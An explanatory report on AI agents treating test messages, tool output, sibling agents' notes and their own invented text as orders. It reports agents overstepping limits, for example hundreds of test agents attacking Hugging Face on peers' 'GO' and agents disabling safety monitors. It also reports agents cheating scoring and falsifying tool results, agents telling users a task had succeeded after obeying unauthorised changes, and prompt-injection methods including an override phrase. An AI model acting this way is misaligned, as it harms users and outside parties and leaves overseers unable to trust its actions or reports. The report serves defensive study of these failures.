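# How AI agents mistake other agents' messages and tool output for instructions

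## What is an unintended instruction, and how does it differ from an attack?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a shell, an email account or a payment service. It reads text from the person who set the task, files, web pages, tool output, its own saved notes and, increasingly, other agents. Most of this text is not an order to the agent. An unintended instruction is text that an agent follows as an order although nobody meant it as one for that agent in that situation.

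Suppose a company runs two agents on its customer database. Agent A has just set up a shared message queue and, to check that it works, posts a realistic-looking message, "delete all records older than 30 days". Agent B takes its work from the same queue and has permission to delete records, so it reads the message and deletes them. Agent A meant the message only as a test, and no attacker was involved. Neither agent crashed or reported an error.

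The model inside agent B has access to the queue only through a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, carries out the actions it requests and delivers messages to it. Modular's *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from a software vendor, describes a loop in which the harness keeps the conversation state, offers the tools, executes approved actions, returns the results and then either prompts the model again or stops. In the example, B's harness fetched the line from the queue and added it to the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next step. The context also contained the owner's original instructions and probably some database output. The model had to work out which of these passages to act on from their wording and any labels the harness had attached.

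A principal is a person, organisation or agent whose instructions an agent should follow. In presenting its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and end users as principals. An agent can also be a principal to another agent. When an orchestrator gives a subagent part of a task, the subagent should follow the orchestrator's instructions within that part. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about its coding agent, points out that the subagent sees the orchestrator's instruction in the place of a user's message, so every task it receives looks fully authorised, including one the user never asked for.

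Authority is the sender's right to have a particular instruction followed. Sibling agents work alongside each other, and neither has authority over the other. A and B are siblings. The same seven words would have been a proper instruction if A had been B's orchestrator, had the owner's permission to prune the database, and had intended them as an instruction.

The definition depends on what the sender meant, so it excludes an order that is intended but unauthorized, as when a colleague with no say over a task tells an agent to change it. Several of the experiments below test this case. They are still relevant to accidents because the agent makes much the same error in both cases, acting without confirming that the order came from someone entitled to give it.

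### Five kinds of unintended instruction

Unintended instructions come in at least five kinds, each with an invented example here:

- Test messages: an agent posts a deletion command to see whether a queue delivers it, and another agent deletes the records.
- Stale prompts: a scheduled prompt still tells an agent every Monday to send the sales figures to a contractor whose contract ended in March.
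- Sibling agents' outputs: a reviewing agent writes "this module should go" among its findings, and a coding agent that reads the findings removes the module.
- Text in tool results or error messages: a failed installation prints "run again with force to overwrite", and the agent overwrites a colleague's configuration.
- Text the agent produced itself: while weighing options an agent notes "refund all affected customers", and later it reads the note as a decision.

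A stale instruction is hard to spot from its wording because it was once valid. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) tested one version of this problem by placing an assistant in a scripted company chat, where it promised a team member to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. In some episodes, the same team member then cancelled the request. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the cancelled request in 69% of runs. In the transcripts, it acknowledges the cancellation, then books the room a few turns later when it learns that the agenda is final. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never made this mistake when the person who had made the request cancelled it directly.

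Tool output is the difficult case because agents need much of what it contains. A setup guide that tells the reader to install a library first is often right, and an agent that ignored it would fail. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built 89 terminal tasks around this difficulty. They moved a necessary piece of information from the user's request into something the agent would come across while working, such as a code comment or command output. They placed a directive unrelated to the task beside it, such as an instruction to create a marker file or register a service. They wrote both in the style of the surrounding file and addressed neither to the agent.

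Of the ten agents tested, the one running on GPT-5.5 was best at using the necessary information. Once it had seen the clue, it completed 85% of the tasks that it could solve with full instructions, but it also carried out the irrelevant directive in 73% of the runs where that directive appeared. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% and carried out the irrelevant directive in only 6%. At least one model from spring 2026 could therefore usually use the necessary information and ignore the irrelevant directive, but being good at finishing tasks does not guarantee this ability. In the most common failure, agents completed the user's task and also carried out the irrelevant directive.

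### Five questions about a message

It is easy to confuse five questions about a message sent to an agent: who sent it, whether anyone has verified the sender's identity, whether the sender may order this action, whether the order is still in force, and whether what the message says is true. In the queue example, nearly every question has a different answer. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model that separates questions like these. Its running example is a $100 expense claim that nobody with the right to approve it has approved. An agent can pass on a signed approval without having the right to sign one, and a properly signed approval can still be false.

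Agent A sent the line, but Agent B may not have known even that, because a queue can deliver a message's text without its provenance, meaning where the message came from and how it arrived.

Nobody verified the sender. If B's harness had shown the label "from: agent A", that wouldn't have proved who sent the message, because any program with write access to the queue could have written the label. But even a reliable check would have changed little here, because verification detects impostors and accidents usually don't involve one. The message really did come from A. A digital signature would have confirmed this, and B could then have deleted the records with greater confidence.

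The queue example goes wrong on authority. A had no right to order a deletion by B. B's own permission to delete records is beside the point, because it settles what the database will accept from B and leaves open on whose word B should act. Nor does general seniority settle the matter. Wei and colleagues make this precise for promises, using the term "standing" for the right to release an agent from one. If an agent has made a commitment $c$ to a person $y$, the people with standing over it are

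$$S(c) = \{y\} \cup D(c) \cup P(c),$$

where $D(c)$ contains anyone whom $y$ has chosen to decide about the promise, and $P(c)$ anyone whom the operator's policy allows to cancel it. A manager who outranks $y$ is not in the set unless the policy puts managers there, while a junior colleague whom $y$ has named is. The same person can have standing over one promise and none over the next, so no single label attached to a sender will do. (An instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that decides which of two conflicting instructions prevails, answers a different question.)

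Models do not reliably make this distinction unaided. When the operator's policy did not cover who may cancel a promise, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol dropped one on the direct word of an uninvolved colleague in 89% and 83% of runs. Some of this was forgetting, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. When given a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel, both mostly went back to ask the person they had made the promise to. This suggests that these larger models lacked the rule more than the ability to apply it. The same policy did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled requests.

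An order may no longer be in force when an agent reads it. In the queue example, A's line was never in force, but suppose the owner had ordered exactly this deletion last month, as a one-off, and the message had sat in the queue until B came online. The deletion would still have been wrong, even though the sender, the verified identity and the authority were all in order. Zhu and colleagues include a time limit among the conditions for a valid authorisation, but warn that a time limit shows that the signature is recent, while the facts behind it may have changed since.

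Truth is the last of the five. A bare command is neither true nor false, so strictly B had nothing to check in A's line. If A had written "the retention period has expired, delete all records older than 30 days", the message would have included a factual claim, and B could have looked up the retention period whoever the sender was. Wei and colleagues treat facts this way in their chat experiment, where anyone may report that a room is closed on Friday and the assistant should check before it drops the booking. Four of their six models checked in at most 35% of runs.

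Authority can make a model act on a claim whether or not the claim is true. Zhu and colleagues gave models the same claim in two versions of a simulated world, one where it was true and one where it was false, and the models could not see any difference between the two. Adding authenticated, delegated authority to the claim made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the protected action more often, by 33 to 42 percentage points in the false world and by a similar amount in the true one. The experiment had only 24 tasks. It also supplied verified identity and delegated authority together, so it cannot show which of the two affected the model's choices.

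### Accidents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to agents, divides it by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the malicious instruction into the prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in outside material, such as a web page or a database entry, that an innocent user's agent reads.

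The survey also distinguishes intentional injection, where an adversary deliberately introduces the instruction, from non-intentional injection, where the instruction emerges in harmless use. The queue example is non-intentional by this definition, but the survey does not describe such a case. Its non-intentional examples are badly worded requests that accidentally override an agent's standing directives, and long conversations in which the agent's behaviour drifts. It covers agents passing instructions to one another only as a way for intentional attacks to spread.

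Others use "prompt injection" more loosely. The security foundation OWASP published a new list of the main risks of language-model applications in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the list defines prompt injection as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even if it comes from a legitimate user, so the sender's intent doesn't matter. The queue example fits more naturally under another entry, "excessive agency", which covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. It is still useful to reserve "prompt injection" for attacks, because some defences work only against attackers and some only against accidents.

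An attacker has reason to disguise an instruction and to keep changing it until it works. Chhabra and colleagues describe commands hidden in the code of web pages and strings of characters optimised by computer search to steer a model. They also cite attacks that adapted to the defence they faced and succeeded 50% of the time against eight different defences. Agent A's line was in plain view and would not have changed over repeated attempts. It was convincing only because a realistic test message resembles a real one. If the harness had required senders to label tests, A would have had no reason to omit the label, whereas an attacker would have lied. Simple conventions may therefore work quite well against accidents even if they provide no security against attacks.

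An unintended instruction can also be harder for an agent to disregard than an attack, because the sender is often someone the agent has good reason to listen to. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, compared the two across 16 models in a simulated world of everyday apps. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has picked, and the agent then finds an email from an acquaintance who thinks that password is too short and proposes another. The acquaintance has no authority over the task. When agents encountered messages like this, they followed them in 46.2% of runs. They followed prompt-injection text, planted in a record and addressed to whoever reads it, in 19.5%. About half of the time, an agent that had read a message like the acquaintance's acted on it and then told the user that the task had succeeded, so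 the user had no reason to check.

The gap is large, but the difference in sender may not explain all of it. The acquaintance's message changes a detail of the task, while the planted text is an instruction to do something outside the task, which is easier to recognise as foreign. The injection results also depended heavily on where the text was placed. Agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise do when it was in an email and 24.3% when it was in a text message. Lia and Dipta also did not test requests from other AI agents, which is the situation in the queue. Their result still casts doubt on whether training a model to be wary of attacks also teaches it to check who is entitled to change a task.

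*Agents of Chaos* (2026) provides similar evidence from a study in which testers made requests to other people's agents. The agents complied with most of these requests, in one case disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. Some testers were deliberately manipulative, including one who invented a deadline, so the study does not estimate how often accidents happen. But if agents refuse only requests that look suspicious, they will not refuse an honest message from a colleague.

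Software filters can also miss unintended instructions. Anthropic gives four reasons why its coding agent might do something dangerous: excessive eagerness to help, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model that pursues goals of its own. Its example of an honest mistake is an agent that treats a shared resource as a test one. Agent B made the opposite mistake and treated a test as real. One of Anthropic's safeguards scans files, web pages and other tool output for attempts to hijack the agent, and adds a warning when it finds one. For example, it looks for web pages that tell the agent to ignore its previous instructions and run a script from an unknown site. It could miss "Delete all records older than 30 days" because that message contains no hijacking attempt and is normal on a database queue.

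Anthropic's second safeguard, a classifier that checks the agent's actions, has a better chance. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool output, and assesses whether the user authorised the action. A mass deletion that no user asked for should fail that test, whatever prompted it. But the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, mostly because it identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader consent than it was. It could also fail if the harness delivered queue messages as user messages, the way a subagent receives its orchestrator's instructions, because A's test line would then look like the user's authorisation.

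The remaining option is for the agent to ignore every instruction that does not come from its user. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences against prompt injection on their terminal tasks. The agents followed fewer irrelevant instructions, but in most cases they also ignored information they needed to finish the job.

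## Which cases have been reported, and what do they show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments rather than real use. Several developers have caught a coding agent answering its own question and then treating the answer as the user's, and one found that an email agent had made up an email. Researchers have also watched agents talk to one another in a laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged notes during tests they should have taken alone. Nobody seems to have published a case quite like the queue accident, in which one agent obeys another's test message and destroys something.

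### Agents that credit their own words to the user

The simplest cases involve a single agent. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos or errors. Claude listed five, then wrote a reply like one a user might give, which dismissed the typos as intentional and ended with "Please deploy". It then published the draft with the typos uncorrected. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude insisted that the message had come from the user. Dwyer runs such agents with their permission prompts turned off and had told them how to publish to some sites, so Claude could act on the invented approval without any further check. The harm was small, because Claude then corrected the typos and published again.

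In Dwyer's other example, Claude invented a message telling it to stop. It had searched for cheap flights, missed some routes and asked whether to search again. It then answered itself with "That's enough, thanks!", added that the user would look up the missing routes by hand, and left the task unfinished. Users may well overlook invented orders to stop because they do no visible damage.

Both accounts are first-hand and come with screenshots. Three months later, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive processor used for AI, and then claimed the user had given the order. In another, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval to save the changes to the project's history. The user in that case shared a full transcript.

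Dwyer first blamed the harness, thinking it was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model's confident denial was reasonable given the false record it was reading. But readers then reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, which makes a bug in one harness less likely to explain all the cases. The alternative is that the model runs past the end of its own turn, writes the user's next line, and then treats that line as the user's. Readers also noticed that the error tends to appear in long conversations that are close to filling the context, but this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody in the discussion measured the pattern.

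A thread by Edward James Young on the forum LessWrong includes a case involving a subagent. Claude, working as a coding agent, had asked whether it should commit some changes and update CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that it reads in later sessions. A notice then arrived that a subagent had finished an experiment, followed by the words "Yes, please commit" and an instruction to change a default setting in the project "going forward". The user had typed none of this and interrupted after Claude had read one file. When the user pointed this out, Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it had changed nothing.

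This is the closest reported case to a subagent's output arriving as though the user had written it, although the notice was properly labeled. It arrived when the user's answer was due, and the false answer followed. A single transcript can't show whether the notice caused the error or merely preceded it. The case is worrying because, if the user had been away, the invented instruction could have gone into CLAUDE.md, and later sessions would have read it as a genuine standing order. The thread includes examples from Claude versions 4.6 and 4.7, so the newer version had not removed the problem.

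Users of other products have reported related mistakes. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complains that the agent acts on messages the user never sent. The report lists places that text resembling a user's message might come from, including summaries, work logs, tool output and the recovery of interrupted replies. The user wants the agent to treat all of it as plain text and to stop and ask when in doubt. The list is part of a request for protection and doesn't establish which of these was the source.

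*Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it inofrmation* describes a milder problem with the search company Kagi's assistant. The model kept insisting that the user was "showing" it material that its own web search had found. This mistake didn't lead the model to obey or disobey anyone's instructions, but if a search result had contained an order, the model would have had reason to think it came from the user.

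### The email that nobody sent

A developer at the software company madewithlove had set up a Claude agent to read and sort each incoming email, decide what to do and send a short summary by phone message. One summary warned of an email that appeared to contain a prompt injection. The developer searched the inbox and found no such email. The only email that had arrived around that time confirmed a registration for an online conference.

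The developer reconstructed most of what had happened from the log. The agent first looked for its email-reading script in the wrong folder, so the command failed. It then made more than 25 calls in about 90 seconds, many of them only to check that the shell still responded. When it found the script, the email came back as 52 kilobytes of data, too much to put into the context, so the harness saved the whole response to a file and gave the model a 2-kilobyte preview. The preview listed the size of the email's body as zero, which is normal for an email in several parts, and ended before the parts began.

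Gmail delivers the body of an email in base64, an encoding that turns data into plain letters and digits, and the agent usually decoded it next. This time it had nothing to decode, so it made up an email in base64 and passed it to a real decoder, which returned a readable email containing an injected instruction.

By then the text appeared to come from a tool, which had returned it exactly as it would have returned a genuine email, even though the model had written it. A harness that labelled every passage by the route it arrived through would have correctly labelled this one "tool output". Catching a case like this requires tracking provenance further back than the last step.

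The agent doesn't seem to have obeyed the instruction it invented, since the developer describes a warning and no harmful action. The case is evidence that an agent can mistake an instruction it made up for someone else's. It doesn't show whether the agent would have complied if the made-up email had contained a less suspicious request, such as moving a meeting.

The evidence about where the text came from is good. The log contains the command with the invented base64, and the fake email named one of the developer's own projects, which the conference email did not mention. The evidence about why it appeared is much weaker, because the log did not include the model's reasoning. madewithlove suggests that the model had seen many training examples in which an email agent meets an injection, and that the warnings in its instructions led it to draw on them. That is plausible, but it is a guess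 from a single run, as the developer acknowledges. The practical advice is better supported. It is to check that an email has a body before asking the model to act on it, and to give the model an accepted way to report that something is missing.

### Agents answering agents

*Agents of Chaos*, in which agents complied with most requests from people who did not own them, also describes an agent that failed to recognise its own messages. A tester asked an agent called Ash to contact another, Flux, on the chat service Discord and compare notes on their projects. Flux's own messages appeared in the channel, correctly labelled with its user ID, but Flux concluded that a second copy of itself had sent them. It began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash accurately described what was happening but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion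 and ended the conversation.

The study's longest loop came from a deliberate test. The tester told Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts, each time adding a comment and a new question, and gave them a first topic, how agents should coordinate. They kept going for about an hour before they shut down the scheduled jobs that drove the exchange. In that time they designed a coordination protocol that no one had requested, and Flux set up another job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. Each agent kept replying because the tester had told it to answer every new message, not because it mistook the other's messages for orders. Their mistake was to follow the tester's order, since the tester had no authority over either agent.

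The researchers got the idea from an accident. Ash and Flux seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more, so a human had partly caused the only apparently spontaneous loop in *Agents of Chaos*. Nobody noticed at the time because the channel looked the same with or without the user's involvement.

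Two other attempts to cause loops had mixed results. When the tester asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes. When the tester asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

All four of these attempts were adversarial. Twenty invited researchers tried to break the agents in the study, which classes the hour-long loop as an attack because someone other than the owner used up the owner's computing resources. The original incident was not adversarial, and neither was a problem during setup, when an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering emails it had already answered. That instruction was genuine but didn't specify when to stop.

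The researchers published logs of the conversations, so this is better evidence of what happened than most bug reports, but it can't show how often such incidents occur. The loop tests used two agents, both running Kimi K2.5. The researchers also let many people message the agents, against the security advice for the OpenClaw software they used, and gave the agents unrestricted shell access. A more careful setup would have prevented some of what happened.

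### The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another

The largest case by far began with a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI gave each agent a program and told it to obtain a hidden string of text, the flag, by exploiting a specific flaw in that program. The agents were supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' notes were among those 198.

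Agents that got stuck came across notes from other stuck agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had asked for this.

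The notes came from sibling agents that wanted help, first with their own tasks and later with joint attempts to cheat the test's scoring. Many were deliberate requests or assignments, though unauthorised. The agents that received them generally knew they came from other agents, but many did not ask whether another agent could authorise what the notes proposed.

In one case, an agent that was considering running code on Hugging Face's systems reasoned that the system and user had asked it to exploit a test target, not an outside company. It paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, reasoning, "GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no more authority over Hugging Face than the first.

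Some agents gave in to other agents against their own interests. Wijk and colleagues describe one that promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay by two hours, but a second agent pressed it to keep its promise for the benefit of hundreds of others, and it seems to have gone ahead. Work also passed down through several agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

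Other agents assumed they had permission when nobody had given an order. One recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then continued because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and proceeded. These cases are hard to cover with a scheme that only checks incoming instructions, because there were none.

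Agents sometimes held back out of the same deference. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, worried that this might be social engineering, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed it, and the first complied. OpenAI also quotes agents that read the notes, judged the activity unethical and declined to join. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% soon took part.

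That figure probably overstates how far agents treated the notes as orders. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 participants gave when they joined at the busiest time, allowing several reasons for each. Of these participants, 97 hoped to learn how the scoring worked, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. For most agents, the notes seem to have mattered mainly because they revealed an opportunity. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that agents were unlikely to find the notes unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' conduct may have helped them justify something they were already inclined to do.

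The influence may still have mattered. An agent may follow an assignment without mentioning it among its reasons, and one that would have cheated alone might not have attacked another company without the other agents' influence. OpenAI concluded that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". According to Anderson, OpenAI partly attributes this to training agents to work as subagents. Wijk and colleagues more cautiously write that agents may have taken their peers' requests and assignments as instructions.

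The investigators had unusually rich material, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, but only six days on site. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they did not have time to check its counts of motives in detail. The individual quotations are therefore stronger evidence than the percentages. Even accurate counts wouldn't show what the same agents would have done without the notes.

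An agent can also go wrong by reading a legitimate sender's instruction too broadly. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two coding agents disabled or weakened their safety monitoring in October 2026, and that OpenAI has left open an overly broad reading of instructions as one possible explanation.

### Missing test messages and incomplete logs

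A minor episode among the OpenAI agents most closely resembles the queue accident. Some agents had set up automatic alerts to go off when the scoring program checked their work. Several set off their own alerts by mistake, and the others received what looked like real results. One agent noticed that its own test had "caused confusion" and decided to correct the record immediately. Wijk and colleagues mention apologies and false alarms, but no serious consequence.

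In another honest mistake, a different agent mixed up two names and posted a message as someone else, which triggered an action that nobody wanted. Partly because of this, some agents decided to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them published keys. At least one agent then seems to have acted on a signed authorisation without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would not have given a sibling agent the authority to approve the action.

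Few other accidents of this kind have been documented. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases, but it covers only agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it would exclude an agent that deleted records because it mistook a test for an order. METR relied mostly on what companies had chosen to publish, and it found that public descriptions often lack the information needed to interpret incidents easily.

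These accidents may be more common than the few reports suggest, because many would look like ordinary work. In the queue example, the database would record a deletion by an agent with permission to delete, and nobody would look further until someone noticed the records were gone. Dwyer similarly suggests that people may notice invented user messages only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

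Finding the cause afterwards is even harder. An ordinary log records the action and perhaps the account that performed it, but to explain the action, an investigator also needs the context the model had at that moment, in its original order and with the labels the harness attached. The transcript on the user's screen may not be enough. If it wrongly shows a line as the user's, the harness may have mislabelled the line or the model may have written it in the user's voice, and only the raw exchange between the harness and the model would show which happened.

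The email agent's log didn't include the model's reasoning, which would have helped explain its actions. When investigators do have the reasoning, as with the OpenAI agents, it often includes several reasons for the same action. Most of the OpenAI transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool results that the agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scoring program.

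Asking the agent is also unreliable. Claude confidently but wrongly told Dwyer that the user had written "Please deploy". In the case from Young's thread, it gave the right answer, but only after the user had denied writing the message. A better test would be to restart the agent from the same point many times, with and without the suspect message, and compare what it does. That requires a saved copy of the context and usually of the systems the agent was working on, and few people keep these for an agent that sorts their email.

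## Why do models follow text that was not meant as an order?

A language model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which includes the operator's rules, the user's request, the files the agent has opened, other agents' reports and the model's own earlier reasoning. Orders have no separate channel, so the model has to recognise which parts of the text are orders.

### From a message to an action

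The harness marks each text with its role and joins the texts in order. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes five standard roles: system (the operator's instructions), user, the model's private reasoning, the model's replies, and tool output. Each role sets how the model should treat the text inside it. The model should respond to a user's text, act on the conclusions of its own reasoning, and treat tool output as information, never as a command.

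Developers train the model to follow these rules, but no software enforces them. Early language models had no roles and continued whatever text they received, so one that read "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?". Users got answers by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Developers later replaced those words with special markers that users cannot insert, but the model still works by predicting the next token. When its output forms a tool call, the harness runs the call.

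Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a project's tests have become slow, and the agent sends a subagent to find out. The agent's context starts with a system marker and the operator's rule that the agent may change files only inside the project folder. A user marker and the user's question follow, then the agent's call to the subagent. The subagent's report comes last, after a tool marker: "The tests load 4 GB of old recordings on every run. Delete the recordings folder and run them again."

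The last sentence is an imperative, but the user asked only for an explanation. The subagent may have meant the sentence as advice for the user, or copied it from the project's documentation. To respond properly, the agent has to infer that the sentence came from the subagent, that the user should decide what to do about it, and that nobody has asked the agent to delete anything. This is harder because a user who wanted the folder deleted would have written much the same thing. The operator's rule doesn't help, since the folder is inside the project.

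Knowing the source of a text doesn't always settle whether it is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an outsider who emails a company to ask when its next model will come out. If the user has asked the agent to summarize new emails, it should just report the question. If the user has asked it to answer them, the question implies an instruction to reveal the date, which the operator has forbidden. Kariyappa and Suh therefore give each message $m_i$ in a context $C$ an instruction component $\psi_I(m_i, C)$, which may be empty, and a data component $\psi_D(m_i, C)$. Both depend on the whole context.

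If $\mathcal{I}(C)$ is the set of all non-empty instruction components, the instructions the model should follow are

$$\mathcal{A}(C) = \mathcal{I}(C) \setminus \{\, i \in \mathcal{I}(C) \mid \exists j \in \mathcal{I}(C),\ \ell_j \succ \ell_i,\ j \text{ conflicts with } i \,\},$$

where $\ell$ is the rank of an instruction's source. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool output. In words, the model should follow every instruction that does not conflict with one from a higher-ranked source.

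For accidents, a lot depends on what counts as a conflict. Neither the operator nor the user forbade deleting the recordings, so once the model has read the subagent's sentence as an instruction, the formula seems to keep it. Kariyappa and Suh avoid this by also treating an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the higher-ranked sources authorised. The rule is sensible, but the model must then judge whether a question about slow tests includes permission to fix them.

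### Harness errors and model errors

In the example, the harness correctly marked the report as tool output. If it had marked the report as a user message, the model would have read a question and then an order, both apparently from the user, and deleting the folder would have been a reasonable response. Only the wording could have shown the model that the order came from the subagent. The mislabeling would be a harness error, and training the model to trust markers more would make the deletion more likely.

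If the sentence is labeled correctly and the model still acts on it as though the user had written it, the error is in the model, and better labels won't fix it.

None of the five standard roles is for another agent, so a harness that uses only these roles has to put a subagent's report under a marker designed for something else. The user marker gives the report too much authority. The tool marker groups it with web pages and directory listings, which is reasonable for a report but wrong for a message from an orchestrator, whose instructions the agent should follow. The harness can add a line of ordinary text, such as "from agent A, for information only", but the model has to interpret that line too, and any other text in the context could contain the same words.

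### Which step fails?

Kariyappa and Suh studied model errors in conversations where every marker was correct. They divide the model's job into three steps: identify the relevant instructions, resolve any conflict by the rank of their sources, and carry out the result in an answer or tool call. Under their definitions, a model that attributes an instruction to the wrong source fails at conflict resolution. An agent that mistook the subagent's advice for an order would probably fail at the same step, because it would have included an instruction that doesn't belong in $\mathcal{A}(C)$.

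Each of their tests began with an instruction in the system message and ended with a user message that conflicted with it. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. At each length, they tested 541 conflicts over the form of the answer, such as letter case or forbidden words, and 1,860 over safety, in which the user tried to extract protected text or override a protection. They ran Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once on each conversation. A program checked each answer, and if an answer broke the system instruction, a language model read the reasoning behind it and judged which step had failed first.

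The step that failed most often depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. When two instructions conflicted over form, models generally failed more often the further apart the instructions were. With nothing between them, Qwen mostly found both instructions but gave priority to the wrong one. In longer conversations, it increasingly failed to identify the relevant instructions. Gemma failed far less often, but its failures shifted the same way.

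On safety conflicts, Qwen still mostly prioritized the wrong instruction, while Claude usually reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its answer. In one case, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code, but when the user asked it to rewrite its instructions as pseudocode, it did so and included the access code.

A smaller test with Gemma shows how much the distance between conflicting instructions can matter. The system message told the model to answer only in English, and the last user message asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked it directly whether the last message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. Gemma could evidently still find the instruction but didn't apply it when answering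 the user.

Prompting models to check their own work closed much of this gap. In a further experiment, Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3 reviewed their drafts against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrote them where necessary, which reduced failures on conflicts over form by 81 to 99%. With this review, Claude also raised unnecessary warnings on 13.9% of comparable requests that contained no conflict.

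The breakdown by step is less certain than the failure rates. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately show how it reached its answer. Their scoring also departs from their definitions. Under the definitions, a model that finds both instructions but overlooks the conflict fails at resolution, but they score it as failing at identification. Some of the apparent forgetting in long conversations may therefore be models overlooking conflicts.

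*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applied the same three steps to nine models and found that eight failed most often at carrying out the result. In the ninth, Gemma4-12B-it, 53.9% of the failures came from not recognising both tasks and the text each applied to. But this analysis covered only answers that matched neither of the model's two tasks. It left out answers that carried out the lower-ranked task perfectly, which is the failure most like obeying an unintended instruction.

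Both studies also used texts that were plainly instructions to the model. The subagent's report is harder to handle, because the model first has to work out who is speaking and whether the sentence is an order.

### Style, wording and role markers

Ye and colleagues tested whether models identify a speaker by the marker or by how the text sounds. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each passage in the markers of all five roles in turn, and recorded the model's internal activations as it read them. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the role from the activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the trace that the markers left. For each token $t$ with activation $h_t$, it gives a probability for every role, such as

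$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t).$$

They first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. Without markers, it scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, it scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The probe had learned from markers alone, yet it responded to style. This suggests that the model represents text marked as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way.

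The result held for four open models on 200 real conversations. When Ye and colleagues put user-written text behind a tool marker, it still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output. Stating the source in plain words also had an effect. The researchers wrote 212 introductions for the same command. Only 24% attributed the command to the user, but these made up the entire top 5% by Userness.

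The Userness scores also predicted whether an agent would obey the command. Ye and colleagues planted the command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and ran 1,000 trials. The agent obeyed in 2% of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest.

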